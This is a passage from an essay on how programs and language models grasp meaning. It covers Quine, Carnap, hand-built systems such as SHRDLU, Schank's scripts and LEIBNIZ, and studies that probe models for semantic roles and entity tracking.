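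Fodor's objection is harder to answer. The tip of a rabbit's ear is part of a rabbit and also part of an ear, so on this translation something is both a rabbit and an ear. Williams considers using the context of the conversation to settle this as well, but the word "ear" can change the topic halfway through a sentence. Someone who defends the rabbit-part translation may then have to accept "This is a white ear, but it is also a mostly black rabbit" as literally true, though most people would take it as a pun.

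The rabbit-stage interpretation works better. If one rabbit spends Tuesday in a hutch, infinitely many stages of it do too, but the linguist can count stages as one whenever they belong to the same rabbit. The stage theorist's nearest equivalent of Fodor's sentence is "Something is both a statue and a lump of clay", which sounds normal. Williams worked out these translations only for a fragment of English, so somebody may yet find a sentence that the stage interpretation can't handle, but given his results, Quine's case for stages looks strong.

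Another reply is that something besides the speakers' assent must fix reference. Many philosophers require a causal connection between a word and what it refers to, which would stop "London" from referring to a distant star. This requirement doesn't settle whether "rabbit" refers to rabbits or to their stages, because both are in the same place and affect people in the same way. David Lewis proposed that some candidates are more natural than others and so more eligible to be what a word means. This might favour whole rabbits, if one accepts that candidates differ in this way and that the difference affects what speakers' words mean.

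Children face a version of the problem. According to *Does the public know what researchers know*, a child who hears "Look at the dog!" might connect the word with the animal, a part of it, what it is doing, or some other object. Some psychologists think that children have built-in biases about this, while others emphasize social cues or general learning abilities. If children everywhere share such habits, the linguist has some evidence that the foreign speaker is like him, which Quine said he was only assuming. That evidence counts more against the idea that the speaker's word refers to parts of an animal than against the idea that it refers to stages of one.

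The argument implies that a program could answer every question about rabbits correctly without showing whether its word "rabbit" stands for rabbits or rabbit stages. The same is true of a person, so if this is a defect in a machine's understanding, people have it too.

### Questions inside and outside a framework

In *Empiricism, Semantics, and Ontology* (1950), the philosopher Rudolf Carnap distinguished two kinds of question about what exists. To talk about a new kind of thing, people need new expressions and rules for using them, which he called a linguistic framework. An internal question is one people ask using those rules. "Did King Arthur actually live?" is internal to the framework of ordinary things, and historians know what would count as evidence. "Is there a prime number greater than a hundred?" is internal to the framework of numbers, and mathematicians answer it by proof.

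An external question is about the framework as a whole, for example whether the world of things is real. Carnap observed that only philosophers ask this, and he thought they had argued about it for centuries because they had framed it wrongly. To call something real is to give it a place in the framework, so the word can't be applied to the framework itself. We can only make a practical choice about whether to talk in terms of things, based on how simple and useful that is. Similarly, "Are there numbers?" has a trivial answer as an internal question, since five is a number, but no true or false answer as an external one.

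On this account, Claire and Paul may not be disagreeing about any fact. If believers have rules for recognising a returned soul, such as asking the clerk about the emperor's private letters, then "Is the clerk Napoleon?" is an internal question for them, while whether to adopt the rules is a practical one. Claire would probably reject this description, because she thinks she has discovered something about the clerk, not just chosen a way of talking.

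Quine would also have rejected it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that he saw no difference in kind between choosing a theory and choosing a language. Scientists use simplicity and usefulness to make both choices, and they test large groups of statements together against experience. Physicists might give up "force equals mass times acceleration" for the same sorts of reasons they would give up any other law, even if somebody insists that it merely defines "force". By this standard, Claire's souls are part of a theory, and Paul can say that the theory is bad.

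Bird (2003), in *Carnap's internal and external questions*, reports that most philosophers think Quine refuted the distinction between internal and external questions, but argues that Carnap's central points stand. Philosophers also disagree about what a framework is. Broughton (2021), in *Carnapian frameworks*, discusses Matti Eklund's view that a framework is a natural language such as English. If Eklund is right, Claire and Paul share a framework whenever they speak the same language, and their disagreement is internal after all.

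The distinction is useful to a reader even if Quine is right that it isn't sharp. Paul can work out what Claire means by asking what would follow about the clerk if her rules were correct, without deciding whether anyone should adopt them.

### One book or three

Ordinary nouns can be puzzling even if the reader has no unusual beliefs about what exists. "The book is heavy and badly argued" sounds fine with its single subject, although only a physical object can be heavy and only a content can be badly argued. A truly ambiguous word can't be used this way. "The bank was muddy and raised its interest rates" is a joke, because "bank" would have to mean two unrelated things at once. "Napoleon lost at Waterloo and eats hay" fails for the same reason if "Napoleon" has to name both a man and a horse.

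The number of books depends on whether the reader counts physical volumes or works. Three copies of *War and Peace* are three books to someone packing a suitcase and one book to someone choosing a novel. The linguist Matthew Gotham pointed out in 2017 that a person who claims to have picked up and mastered three books needs both three volumes and three works. Three copies of one novel don't meet this condition, and neither do three novels bound in one volume.

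James Pustejovsky's *The Generative Lexicon* (1995) gives nouns such as "book" a combined type, part physical object and part information, and each adjective selects the part it needs. David Liebesman and Ofra Magidor argued in 2017 that combined objects are unnecessary, since a physical book can itself be badly argued because of the text printed in it. Noam Chomsky drew a more radical conclusion from examples such as a planned book that will weigh five pounds if its author ever writes it. He doubted that "book" by itself stands for anything in the world, and held that people use such words to refer to things from different points of view.

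Liebesman and Magidor's proposal has the advantage of not requiring anything strange to exist, but it needs Gotham's counting rule or something like it. A programmer has to choose as well. A program that treats "physical thing" and "text" as kinds with no members in common will reject the sentence about the book unless somebody adds a rule that connects the two.

### An ontology inside a program

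In computing, an ontology is an explicit list of kinds of things, usually arranged from general to specific, with the relations that may hold between them. *Context and ontology in understanding of dialogs* (Zadrozny, 1995) describes a program for arranging meetings that Zadrozny and his colleagues developed at IBM, with an ontology built into its grammar. Most grammars have a single category of noun phrase, but this one had separate categories for places, durations and times, and divided times further into months, hours and so on. It therefore classed "January" as a month and a time as well as a noun.

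These categories helped the program exclude readings. "Schedule a meeting with Bob" could mean that Bob will attend the meeting, or that the program and Bob should schedule it together, as in "Dance a tango with Bob!" English grammar allows both. Zadrozny added a rule that in the calendar application people do not modify actions, which leaves only the first reading.

The program used the conversation so far to rule out other readings. When it had asked for a time and the user typed "8", it took this as an hour. It then had to ask "Morning or afternoon?", because neither the ontology nor its first question determined which was meant. "4 to 6" can mean four minutes to six or a two-hour period, but meetings in this calendar could start only at five-minute steps, so 5:56 was impossible. If the user answered a question about the date with "on November 11th with Martin", the program recorded the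 date and added Martin as a participant.

The grammar had only about a hundred constructions and a few hundred words. Zadrozny's team reused the approach for banking and insurance quotes, supplying different background knowledge for each. The rule about Bob shows the drawback of this approach. It is false outside the calendar, since people do schedule things together. If Bob is the secretary who keeps the diary, the user may mean the reading that the program excludes, and the program would book a meeting with him by mistake.

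### A sense that two people can check

Ostapov's engineer and the examiner who checks the program must share an ontology as well as a dictionary and a grammar. They can then agree on part of a sentence's sense, which Ostapov called its "objective component".

The ontology he chose was empiricist and owed much to Bertrand Russell. In it, the world consists of physical objects, each occupying a region of space at a given time. A fact is something these objects do or something that happens to them, and a statement is true if it agrees with the facts. The examiner then asks the program simple questions, such as who lost and where, and logical questions whose answers it has to infer. The ontology doesn't include souls that move from body to body, so an answer that put Napoleon in Lyon would be a mistake.

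In Carnap's terms, Ostapov made the examination internal to a framework. Once both parties accept the framework, the questions have right answers, and a disagreement about an answer points to an error. This helps anyone testing software. But "objective" here means little more than "shared". Two believers in migrating souls could agree on their own ontology, dictionary and grammar, and give a passing grade to a program that said Napoleon was a clerk. Ostapov would answer that his ontology rests on physics. That is a reason to prefer it, but it comes from outside the examination.

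The three assumptions also don't quite guarantee agreement. An empiricist can own a horse called Napoleon, and a reader can't tell from a dictionary which Napoleon a writer had in mind. Ostapov relies on earlier sentences to work that out. He also admits that words such as "good", "beauty" and "love" have no standard meaning and depend on the author's feelings. Even some military facts are hard to describe as regions of space and time. Both the French and the Russians claimed victory at Borodino in 1812, and nobody could tell who had won from an exact record of where every soldier stood alone.

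### Categories that nobody wrote in

Nobody gives a language model a list of kinds, but Rhee (2026), in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, argues that it acquires something comparable from the ways people use words. A model can connect "Paris" with France in a question about capitals and with museums in a question about the Louvre, and can distinguish both uses from Paris, Texas. Rhee calls such an organised pattern of uses, contrasts and corrections a "referential profile", and thinks a model uses the context to select the relevant part of it. Whether this amounts to referring to the city is a separate question, but distinguishing one Paris from another is the kind of work Zadrozny did by hand.

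Janosch Haber and Massimo Poesio tested nouns with several senses in 2021. People judged how similar the senses were and whether one sentence could combine them, and the researchers compared the similarity ratings with the numerical representations that language models gave the same words. The best model, BERT Large, clearly separated unrelated senses. It also separated some related senses but consistently failed to separate others. BERT is small and old by current standards, so its failures are weak evidence of what models can do now. But the results suggest that a model may learn the easy distinction between the two meanings of "bank" before the harder one between "book" as a physical object and "book" as its contents.

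Researchers can also look for categories inside a model. In 2024, a team at Anthropic led by Adly Templeton found a pattern of activity in the model Claude 3 Sonnet that appeared when a text mentioned the Golden Gate Bridge. It appeared for mentions in several languages and for pictures of the bridge. When the team artificially strengthened the pattern, the model began to describe itself as the bridge. Deciding what to call the pattern raises a difficulty like the one Quine's linguist faced. The pictures and translations rule out "the words 'Golden Gate'", but they fit "views of the bridge" or "the bridge at a moment" about as well as "the bridge".

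Some of the categories would not have occurred to an engineer. Javier Ferrando and colleagues, also in 2024, studied how Google's Gemma 2 models processed the names of basketball players, films, cities and songs. They found one pattern for names that a model could answer questions about correctly and another for names that it could not, and both patterns held across all four kinds of name. Strengthening the pattern for unknown names could make a model decline questions about famous people, while strengthening the other made it invent facts about people who did not exist.

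## What did understanding amount to in programs whose knowledge was written by hand?

Engineers who write a program's knowledge by hand must first decide what the program should do when it understands a sentence. Many of them used some version of the definition in *Object-oriented semantics of English in natural language understanding system* (Ostapov, 2011), which is that a program understands English if it can translate sentences into an internal representation and use that representation to give valid answers to a researcher's questions. The representation is a set of formulas or data records in a fixed format, so the program can search and combine them regardless of the original wording.

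This treats understanding as an ability. It leaves engineers to choose the format, write rules for translating sentences into it, and supply whatever knowledge the answers require.

### A world of toy blocks

Terry Winograd's program SHRDLU, which he wrote at MIT and described in a 1972 book, could talk about a simulated table with blocks, pyramids and a box on it. A user typed commands, questions and statements, and a simulated robot arm moved the objects.

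The program stored the scene as short statements, for example that B1 is a block, that B1 is red and that B1 supports B2. It turned whatever the user typed into a small program and ran it. For the phrase "a red cube which supports a pyramid", as Winograd (1973), in *A Procedural Model of Language Understanding*, explains, it set up a search with five goals:

- X1 is a block
- X1 is red
- X1 has equal sides
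- X2 is a pyramid
- X1 supports X2

The program worked down its list of goals, and whenever one failed, it went back and tried another object. It could use the same list to pick out a cube to move or to check whether a particular object fitted the description.

"Put the blue pyramid on the block in the box" can be parsed in two ways. Either the pyramid is on the block and should go into the box, or it should go onto a block that is in the box. SHRDLU's parser first tried "the blue pyramid on the block" as the description of one object. Because "the" suggests that such an object exists, the program immediately searched the scene for it. It found none, so it went back and took "the blue pyramid" as the thing to move and "on the block in the box" as the destination. It used facts about the scene while still working out the grammar.

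SHRDLU also kept a record of its goals, so it could answer a series of "why" questions about a pyramid it had moved. It answered that it moved the pyramid to clear a cube, cleared the cube to put it on another one, did that to build a stack, and built the stack "because you asked me to". But when the user asked whether a pyramid can support a pyramid, it replied that it didn't know, because the scene contained no example and the program couldn't examine its own procedures. It tried to stack two pyramids when the user told it to, and failed.

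Winograd chose a tiny world so that he could supply nearly all the knowledge that mattered in it. In *Five Lectures on Artificial Intelligence* (1974), he told an audience in Tokyo that a program for translating newspapers would need all the varied knowledge that people bring to them. He also illustrated what his own program lacked with the sentence "I dropped a bottle of Coke on the table and it broke." If the speaker has just asked for the tool box, "it" means the table, because nobody repairs a Coke bottle. If the speaker has just asked for the furniture polish, "it" means the bottle, because it would be silly to polish a broken table. To tell which, a listener has to know about bottles, tools and polish, and also ask why the speaker is mentioning the accident.

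### Primitive acts and scripts

Roger Schank wanted a representation that would cover everyday life and not depend on any particular language. In *Language and Memory*, Schank (1980) recalls noticing that "give", "take", "buy" and "sell" all involve a transfer. He and his students reduced verbs to a small set of primitive acts, including ATRANS for a change of possession, PTRANS for a change of place, MTRANS for passing on information and INGEST for eating or drinking. A program could then draw the same conclusions from sentences that described the same act in different words.

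In an early version of this scheme, "I want money" became something like "I want money to go to me". Later, Schank required every transfer to have an actor, an object, a giver and a recipient, and the analysis became "I want someone to transfer money from himself to me". The English sentence has no giver, but the program adds one because the format requires it.

Schank writes that his group cared more about whether the primitives were usable than whether they were ultimately correct. Winograd thought that no fixed set of elements could be correct. He pointed out that people who use "chair", "stool" and "bench" every day can't define them exactly, and that "democracy" is even harder to define. Schank's students nevertheless got useful results from the primitives. Their program MARGIE could paraphrase a sentence about a strangling and infer from "John gave Mary some aspirin" that Mary was sick.

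Primitives describe single acts, but stories leave many acts out. In *Using Knowledge to Understand*, Schank proposed filling these gaps with scripts, which are standard sequences of acts in a familiar situation. The restaurant script has four scenes: entering, ordering, eating and leaving. Schank applies it to a three-sentence story in which John goes into a restaurant, orders a hamburger, finds it tasteless and gets the waitress to shout at the chef.

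The first sentence matches the start of the script. The second matches the end of the ordering scene and the end of the eating scene, so a program can assume that John also sat down and received his food. The script has a role for a waitress, which explains why "the waitress" can appear in the story without an introduction. The complaint fits nowhere in the restaurant script, so Schank had to attach another script for complaining.

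He also saw that scripts could not cover every situation. In his example, John hopes to be made chief supervisor at his plant and decides to get hold of some arsenic. Most readers suspect a murder, though few have met this situation before, and it would be absurd to write a script for it. Schank proposed that a program should work out John's plan from general knowledge of goals and ways of reaching them. But the plans people use to gain power are complicated, so he began with the simpler plans of a hungry bear in a wood.

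### A sentence in LEIBNIZ

Ostapov's program, LEIBNIZ, used a modified list of Schank's acts but stored more about the people and things involved. It ran on an ordinary PC and had about 2,400 words in its dictionaries. Ostapov wrote it in Prolog, a programming language based on logic. Its main building blocks were typed predicates, which were records with a fixed set of fields for one type of thing. The record for a person had fields for sex, name, profession and the shape of the nose. The record for an action included who did it, to whom, where, when and with what. The record for an event described a change of state, such as falling ill.

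The dictionary entry for a verb lists what can fill these fields. Ostapov gives the entry for "shoot" in the sense of killing someone. It classes the act as PROPEL, applying a force to an object, and requires a person as subject, a person as object and a weapon as the tool. It also moves the victim along a scale of health from +50 to −100, which stands for death. A program with this entry can infer that someone who was shot is dead, even if the text doesn't state it. The program needs further entries for a victim who survives or for shooting a film.

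LEIBNIZ uses the same lists to reject nonsense such as "A man plays physic" (Ostapov means the science), since the entry for "play" does not allow a science as its object. The lists also help with ambiguity. In "A man works with magnetic field", the word "with" and the abstract noun rule out a field as a place of work. But an incomplete list can make the program reject sensible sentences. If the entry for "play" allowed only games and musical instruments, the program would also reject "The children are playing doctor."

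The program draws conclusions with if-then rules called Horn clauses, which have one conclusion and any number of conditions:

P ← Q₁, Q₂, …, Qₙ

P is true if all the Qs are. Suppose the program has to find out whether Petrov has a weapon, and its database says only that he has a pistol. Its knowledge base defines a pistol as a weapon that one holds in the hand. A simplified rule for this case would be:

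x has a weapon ← x has y, y is a weapon

With a pistol as y, both conditions are true, and the program concludes that Petrov has a weapon.

Definitions like that of "pistol" have to end somewhere, or the program will loop forever. Ostapov therefore divides a vocabulary S into layers S₀, S₁, …, Sₙ that have no words in common. Definitions of the words in S₁ may use only words from S₀, definitions in S₂ only words from S₀ and S₁, and so on. The words in S₀, the primitives, have no definitions. If "thing", "hand" and "harm" are primitives, "weapon" could be in S₁ and "pistol" in S₂.

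This rules out circularity, but it does not determine which words are primitive. One could define either "buy" or "sell" in terms of the other, and a vocabulary in which every word is primitive also satisfies the definition. Ostapov adds that primitives should have a single meaning that is "intuitively obvious". That meaning may be obvious to the engineer, but the program has only the procedures the engineer wrote for the word.

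Ostapov (2012), in *Inference and Plausible Reasoning in a Natural Language Understanding System*, gives an example that shows the whole process. Someone types a sentence saying that "the man shot a girl" at eight in the evening on 7 November, at number 9 in a street called Street1. The parser finds the subject, the verb, the object, the time and the place. The program then creates records for them and links these by code numbers. With most fields left out and the codes invented, the result looks roughly like this:

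```
person(p1, male, name unknown)
person(p2, female, name unknown)
time(t1, 7 November, 20:00)
place(l1, Street1, house 9)
action(a1, PROPEL, shoot, subject p1, object p2, time t1, place l1)
```

The question "Who shot a girl in 9 Street1 Street?" produces a similar action record with no subject. Comparing the two records leads only to an unnamed man. But the database also shows that Petrov met a friend at that address, is a criminal and has a pistol. LEIBNIZ looks for a person who was at the place, had a motive and had the means. Its article on shooting people lists getting money as a motive for criminals, so Petrov passes all three checks, and the program answers "Petrov". When asked why Petrov did it, the program answers "subject is criminal".

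The chain of reasoning is impressive for a small program, but the answer is bad. None of the sentences says that Petrov shot anyone, and a careful reader would reply that the text doesn't tell us. Ostapov calls the method plausible reasoning and warns that its results are only as reliable as the facts and rules behind them, but the printed answer includes no such warning. It presents what somebody might suspect as something the text says, which would matter a great deal in police work, one of the uses he proposes.

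### Four levels, and how much of them existed

Ostapov places LEIBNIZ third on a scale of four levels of computer understanding.

| Level | What the program works with | What this allows |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Grammatical roles such as subject, object, place and time | Answers to simple questions |
| 2 | A semantic net, in which labelled relations connect words or concepts, with little detail about each | Answers to many questions by inference |
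| 3 | Typed predicates, scales and encyclopedic definitions | Inferences about the properties of things and how actions change them |
| 4 | All this in a robot with senses and moving parts | Learning basic words from the things and actions they stand for |

Ostapov puts Schank's programs on the second level because most of their knowledge about actions was in the rules of inference. The robot on the fourth level is also his answer to the philosopher John Searle, who denied that running a program is enough for understanding. Even at that level, Ostapov says, abstract words such as "love" and "truth" remain an open problem.

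The scale is a reasonable plan for an engineer who starts with grammar and adds knowledge, but it works less well as a general measure of understanding. A language model has no typed predicates and may have no body, so it should rank near the bottom, yet it can answer far more questions about a text than LEIBNIZ could.

Ostapov built only the first three levels, and he published little evidence about how well the third one works. *Question Answering in a Natural Language Understanding System Based on Object-Oriented Semantics* (Ostapov, 2011) prints a short sea story with some of the program's answers. LEIBNIZ correctly reports that Brown was a mate and that a mysterious voice told the captain to sail north-west. It answers "What did the captain say?" with "ship's company saved man". The program has correctly replaced "him" with "man", but the answer is incomplete because the captain says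 several other things in the story. The papers on LEIBNIZ contain worked examples like these, but no accuracy figures and no tests on texts that somebody else had chosen. The fourth level was only a proposal, as were the systems for managing companies and solving crimes.

### Why the knowledge ran out

Adding words to a program like this makes the existing ones harder to interpret. In a world of toy blocks, the program doesn't need an entry for "pen", but in a larger world it may need to tell one kind of pen from another. In 1960 the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel gave the example of a child who has lost his toy box and finally finds it, followed by the sentence "The box was in the pen." Readers know that the box was in a playpen because it would not fit inside a writing pen. Bar-Hillel thought a translation program could handle such sentences only with a universal encyclopedia, an idea he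 called "utterly chimerical".

The number of combinations also grows quickly. If ten words in a sentence have three senses each, there are 3¹⁰, or 59,049, ways to choose among them, before anyone considers the grammar. Restrictions like those in the entry for "play" eliminate most of these. But people constantly use words in ways that break the restrictions, and each exception needs a rule that doesn't conflict with the others. Schank's restaurant script had to start when someone went out to eat, but not when someone delivered fuel oil to a restaurant. Even in the blocks world, "pick up" meant lifting when applied to one block and putting away when applied to all the toys.

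Ostapov recognized part of this problem, arguing that writing a special structure for every word leads to a "deadlock" because there are so many words. Typed predicates reduce the work, since hundreds of nouns can share the record for a thing. But somebody still has to write the definitions, motives and scripts, which contain most of the knowledge.

The largest attempt to write all this knowledge down is Cyc, which the American computer scientist Douglas Lenat began in 1984. By 2017 his company had recorded about 24.5 million facts and rules. Cyc has had commercial uses. Lenat had also hoped it would learn to read ordinary text well enough to take over the work of writing facts and rules, but it never did. By 2017 most researchers had long since turned to statistical methods, which get information about words from large collections of text.

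### The case for writing meanings down

Marjorie McShane, a linguist at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, thinks the field gave up on hand-written knowledge too early. In *Linguistics for the Age of AI* (2021), she and Sergei Nirenburg describe agents that translate each sentence into an explicit meaning representation, using a lexicon of about 30,000 word senses and an ontology of about 9,000 concepts. They argue that people who work with a machine on something important, such as a medical decision, need to know why it reached a conclusion. An engineer can inspect an explicit representation and correct the entry that caused a mistake.

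McShane doesn't accept that the work of writing knowledge by hand rules out the approach. Statistical systems also relied on a great deal of human labour, since people had to label their training data. An agent can stop analysing a sentence once it has understood enough to decide how to act, as people often do. And an agent that starts with a good lexicon could learn more words by reading and by asking people.

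Her argument about inspection is the stronger one. Anyone can trace LEIBNIZ's wrong answer about Petrov to three checks and a rule about criminals, but nobody can yet trace a language model's mistakes so easily. The argument about cost has become harder to defend. McShane and her colleagues have shown their agents mostly in limited roles, such as a simulated patient for medical students, while language models handle toy boxes and pens in ordinary text without hand-written entries for those words.

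Her own group now combines the two approaches. In work published in 2023, Sanjay Oruganti, Nirenburg, McShane and Jesse English used a language model to add entries to their agent's lexicon and checked the quality of those entries automatically. They began with a narrow class of entries, multiword expressions that mean the same as a verb already in the lexicon.

Other researchers let the language model do the translating. In LINC, a system that Theo Olausson, Alex Gu and colleagues presented in 2023, a language model turns each sentence of a puzzle into a logical formula, and a separate program, called a theorem prover, works out what follows. On one set of artificial puzzles, a fairly small model with a prover did better than GPT-4 reasoning in words. Both models are old now, so the comparison is weak evidence about current ones. Dividing the work this way is still attractive, because the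 prover makes no mistakes in logic and people can read the formulas.

LINC could still fail when the translation left out something too obvious to mention, such as the fact that Harry is a person. The prover then can't apply a rule about what people learn from books to him, and it can't detect the omission because it has only the formulas. By the definition Ostapov used, the whole system understands a sentence if its answers are valid, but the language model now does the work for which he needed a dictionary, a grammar and an encyclopedia.

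## What does it take to grasp what a sentence says about the world?

Ostapov counted valid answers as understanding, however a program arrived at them. Philosophers have more often asked what someone has to know to give such answers. Many, following Frege and Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Tractatus* (1921), hold that a person understands a sentence if he knows what would have to be the case for it to be true, even if he doesn't know whether it is true. Nobody knows whether Napoleon sneezed on the morning of Waterloo, but English speakers know what would have had to happen for "Napoleon sneezed that morning" to be true.

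### Truth conditions and inferences

The circumstances in which a sentence would be true are its truth conditions. (They often depend on who is speaking and when, so strictly they belong to an utterance.) People understand any number of sentences they have never met before, so they can't have learned these conditions one sentence at a time. In "Truth and Meaning" (1967), the American philosopher Donald Davidson proposed that the conditions for whole sentences follow from a limited number of facts about words. For two dogs called Rex and Fido, these would be enough:

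- "Rex" names Rex, and "Fido" names Fido
- a sentence of the form "x bit y" is true if the thing named before "bit" bit the thing named after it

It follows that "Rex bit Fido" is true if Rex bit Fido. This seems uninformative only because the sentence and the explanation are both in English. Someone who knew no French would learn something from being told that "Rex a mordu Fido" is true if Rex bit Fido.

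The British philosopher Michael Dummett objected that this doesn't explain what it is to know a truth condition. If it means being able to state the condition, the person must already understand that statement, and we then have to explain what understanding it involves. If it means being able to recognise when the condition holds, it's hard to see how anyone knows the truth condition of a sentence about Napoleon's sneeze, since no evidence survives.

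In *Making It Explicit* (1994), the American philosopher Robert Brandom defended the rival view that to understand a sentence is to know what follows from it, what would justify it and what it rules out. A parrot trained to squawk "That's red" whenever it sees something red might be right as often as a person, but in Brandom's view it doesn't understand, because it can't conclude that the thing is coloured or that it isn't green. A word's inferential role is what it contributes to such reasoning. For example, the role of "and" is to let you infer "A and B" from A and B, and either one from "A and B".

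Not every set of rules gives a word a meaning, though. In 1960 the logician Arthur Prior invented the word "tonk" and gave it two rules. From A you may infer "A tonk B", and from "A tonk B" you may infer B. Anyone who accepted both rules could get from "Napoleon lost" to "The moon is made of cheese" in two steps. Defenders of inferential roles replied that rules for a new word must not allow new conclusions in the old vocabulary, which excludes "tonk". Truth conditions give a shorter explanation of why "tonk" fails. If A is true and B is false, the first rule requires "A tonk B" to be true and the second requires it to be false.

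The two views expect some of the same things of a reader, because entailment links inference to truth. Sentence A entails sentence B if B is true in every circumstance in which A is true. So we can test a computer by describing a situation and asking what is true in it, or by giving it a sentence and asking what follows from it.

### Who bit whom

"The dog bit the man" and "The man bit the dog" contain exactly the same words. To show the difference, logicians separate the predicate, "bit", from its arguments, the dog (d) and the man (m), and write the arguments in a fixed order:

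- The dog bit the man: Bit(d, m)
- The man bit the dog: Bit(m, d)
- The man was bitten by the dog: Bit(d, m)

The passive sentence "The man was bitten by the dog" starts with the man, but it has the same formula as "The dog bit the man", Bit(d, m), and is true in the same circumstances. Bit(d, m) doesn't entail Bit(m, d), since the man may not have bitten the dog. It does entail that something bit the man, or ∃x Bit(x, m).

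Adding details to a sentence usually adds entailments. Linguists often represent this with another idea of Davidson's, which is to treat the event as a thing in its own right. "The dog bit the man in the park" becomes:

∃e (Biting(e) ∧ Agent(e, d) ∧ Patient(e, m) ∧ In(e, park))

"The dog bit the man in the park" means that there was an event, it was a biting, the dog did it, it was done to the man, and it took place in the park. Removing the last part leaves "The dog bit the man", which therefore follows. "Not" reverses the inference, so if the dog didn't bite the man, it didn't bite him in the park. "Nearly" can't be deleted in this way, because a dog that nearly bit the man didn't bite him.

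The obvious way to test whether a language model grasps what a sentence says is to ask it questions about the sentence. In *Testing AI on language comprehension tasks reveals insensitivity to underlying meaning*, Dentella, Günther and colleagues (2024) asked seven models, including GPT-4, and 400 people questions about short texts. One text said that John deceived Mary and Lucy was deceived by Mary, and the question was whether Mary deceived Lucy. As a group, the models did no better than guessing, and they often changed their answers when the researchers repeated a question.

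That result comes from models of 2023 and early 2024. Newer ones have little trouble with passives. In *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-OSS, a fairly small OpenAI model, sentences such as "The swimmer who the polite politician advised avoided the accountant near the clever gardener." It put them into the passive correctly 94% of the time, which would be hard to do if it confused the swimmer with the accountant. It was weaker at syllogisms, getting 76% right. One required it to infer that no gamblers are polite agents, given that no polite agents are painters and all gamblers are painters.

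### Looking for the roles inside a model

Right answers don't show how a model represents the dog and the man, so researchers also look inside the model. A language model turns each word or word part into a long list of numbers, called a vector, and revises it in a series of layers. These numbers are the model's activations. Researchers run many sentences through the model, label each one with the right answer, such as who did the biting, and train a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict the label from the activations. If the probe succeeds on new sentences, the activations contain the information in a form that is easy to extract.

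Training may teach the task to the probe even if the model never learned it. Griffiths and Musolesi (2026), in *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models*, controlled for this by training the same kind of classifier on networks that had learned nothing. The questions were like "Who took a walk?", and the score measured how much the predicted words overlapped with the correct ones. At their largest model size, which is still tiny, the score was 26 out of 100 for the untrained network, 45 for a network that had learned to predict words in Wikipedia articles, and 66 for one that was then fully retrained on the questions themselves. Word prediction alone therefore accounted for nearly half of the improvement from 26 to 66.

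Denning, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?*, made the test harder by using only events in which either party could plausibly have been the agent. They took 94 sentences, such as "The lawyer saved the author", and wrote a passive version of each that kept the roles, "The author was saved by the lawyer", and an active version that swapped them, "The author saved the lawyer." Then they measured how similar each version's whole-sentence vector was to the original's in the language models BERT, GPT-2, Llama 2 and Persimmon.

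In all four, the original was closer to the sentence with the opposite meaning than to the passive sentence with the same meaning. When 117 people compared such sentences, they rated the passive as more similar to the original.

Two vectors can be alike overall and still differ in the few numbers that record the roles. Denning and colleagues therefore wrote 1,200 more sentences about people giving each other things, in twelve grammatical forms, from "The man gave the woman the milk" to "It was the woman who the milk was given to by the man." They trained a classifier on ten of the forms to tell whether two sentences had the same giver and receiver, then tested it on the other two. Guessing would give 50%. Most results were below 60%, and the best layer of any model averaged about 63%, with scores between 32% and nearly 100% depending on which forms they had left out.

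They did find the roles in another part of BERT. An attention head is a component that determines how much the vector for one word draws on the vectors for others. A classifier using the pattern of one such head could tell 79% of the time whether two sentences had the same roles. For comparison, about 70% of the people rated the pair with matching roles as more similar than the pair with opposite roles, but this doesn't measure human accuracy, because nobody asked them who gave what to whom.

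The models were small, already old in 2025 and trained only to predict words, so the study is weak evidence about current systems. Denning and colleagues also looked mainly at one vector per sentence, usually the one for the full stop, and used classifiers that can find only simple patterns. Their results show that these models gave the roles much less weight than people do, but the models may still have contained information about them.

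McCoy and colleagues looked for a specific structure. If a model represented a sentence by adding up the vectors for its words, "The dog bit the man" and "The man bit the dog" would come out the same. Suppose that "dog" is 2 and "man" is 5, so that either sentence adds up to 7, leaving the verb aside. To keep them apart, one can multiply each word by a vector for its role, say (1, 0) for the subject and (0, 1) for the object, before adding:

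- The dog bit the man: 2 × (1, 0) + 5 × (0, 1) = (2, 5)
- The man bit the dog: 5 × (1, 0) + 2 × (0, 1) = (5, 2)

Real vectors have thousands of numbers, and the model can stretch and rotate them, so you can't see the pattern just by looking. McCoy and colleagues fitted a formula of this kind to the activations of GPT-OSS, then replaced the model's vectors for the input with the ones from the formula. The model's accuracy fell by less than three percentage points on each of six tasks.

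The researchers also edited the vectors. Given "The economists stopped the polite tourists", they subtracted the part for "polite" describing the object and added the part for "polite" describing the subject. The model then responded as if it had read about polite economists. Across 31 kinds of edit, the answer changed in the intended way about 90% of the time. This is better evidence than a probe can give, because it shows that the model uses the structure. It doesn't settle whether having such a structure amounts to understanding.

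The two studies probably don't conflict. McCoy and colleagues examined how seven models represented the full stop after sentences of varying grammar, and found that this representation mostly recorded word order. The first noun is the agent in an active sentence and the patient in a passive one, so a simple classifier using only word order can't identify the roles in a grammatical form it wasn't trained on.

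### Following a situation as it changes

Someone who knows what each sentence of a story says should also know how things stand at the end. Drożdż and Heilbron (2026), in *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance*, tested this with very short stories about tidying a room. In one of them, Mia puts a pen into a small box, notices a coin in a drawer, moves the coin to a basket, finds a wallet there and puts the wallet into the small box. The task is to say where the coin is at the end.

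People who had to name the place were right 87% of the time with one object and 65% of the time with three. Two models from 2024, Llama 3.3 and Qwen 2.5, each with about 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), were almost always right. They did just as well with invented words like "wawed" and with stories in which somebody puts a volcano into a drawer, so they weren't relying on where people usually keep things.

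The comparison favours the models somewhat. People had 40 seconds to read a story and 15 to answer, while a model has access to every word throughout. At least in the published examples, a reader could also answer without knowing where the wallet was, by finding the last sentence that mentions the coin and seeing where it went.

Models may well do something like this. In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave CodeLlama, a 2023 model, descriptions of seven numbered boxes, followed by instructions to put objects in, take them out or move them, and a question about one box. They trained probes on the model at the point where it was about to answer. Probes for whether an object was in the box in question were right nearly 90% of the time, but probes for which box each mentioned object was in were right less than 30% of the time. Winograd's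 SHRDLU kept a record of where every block was and updated it after each move, whereas CodeLlama apparently keeps no such record and retrieves the relevant information when asked about a box.

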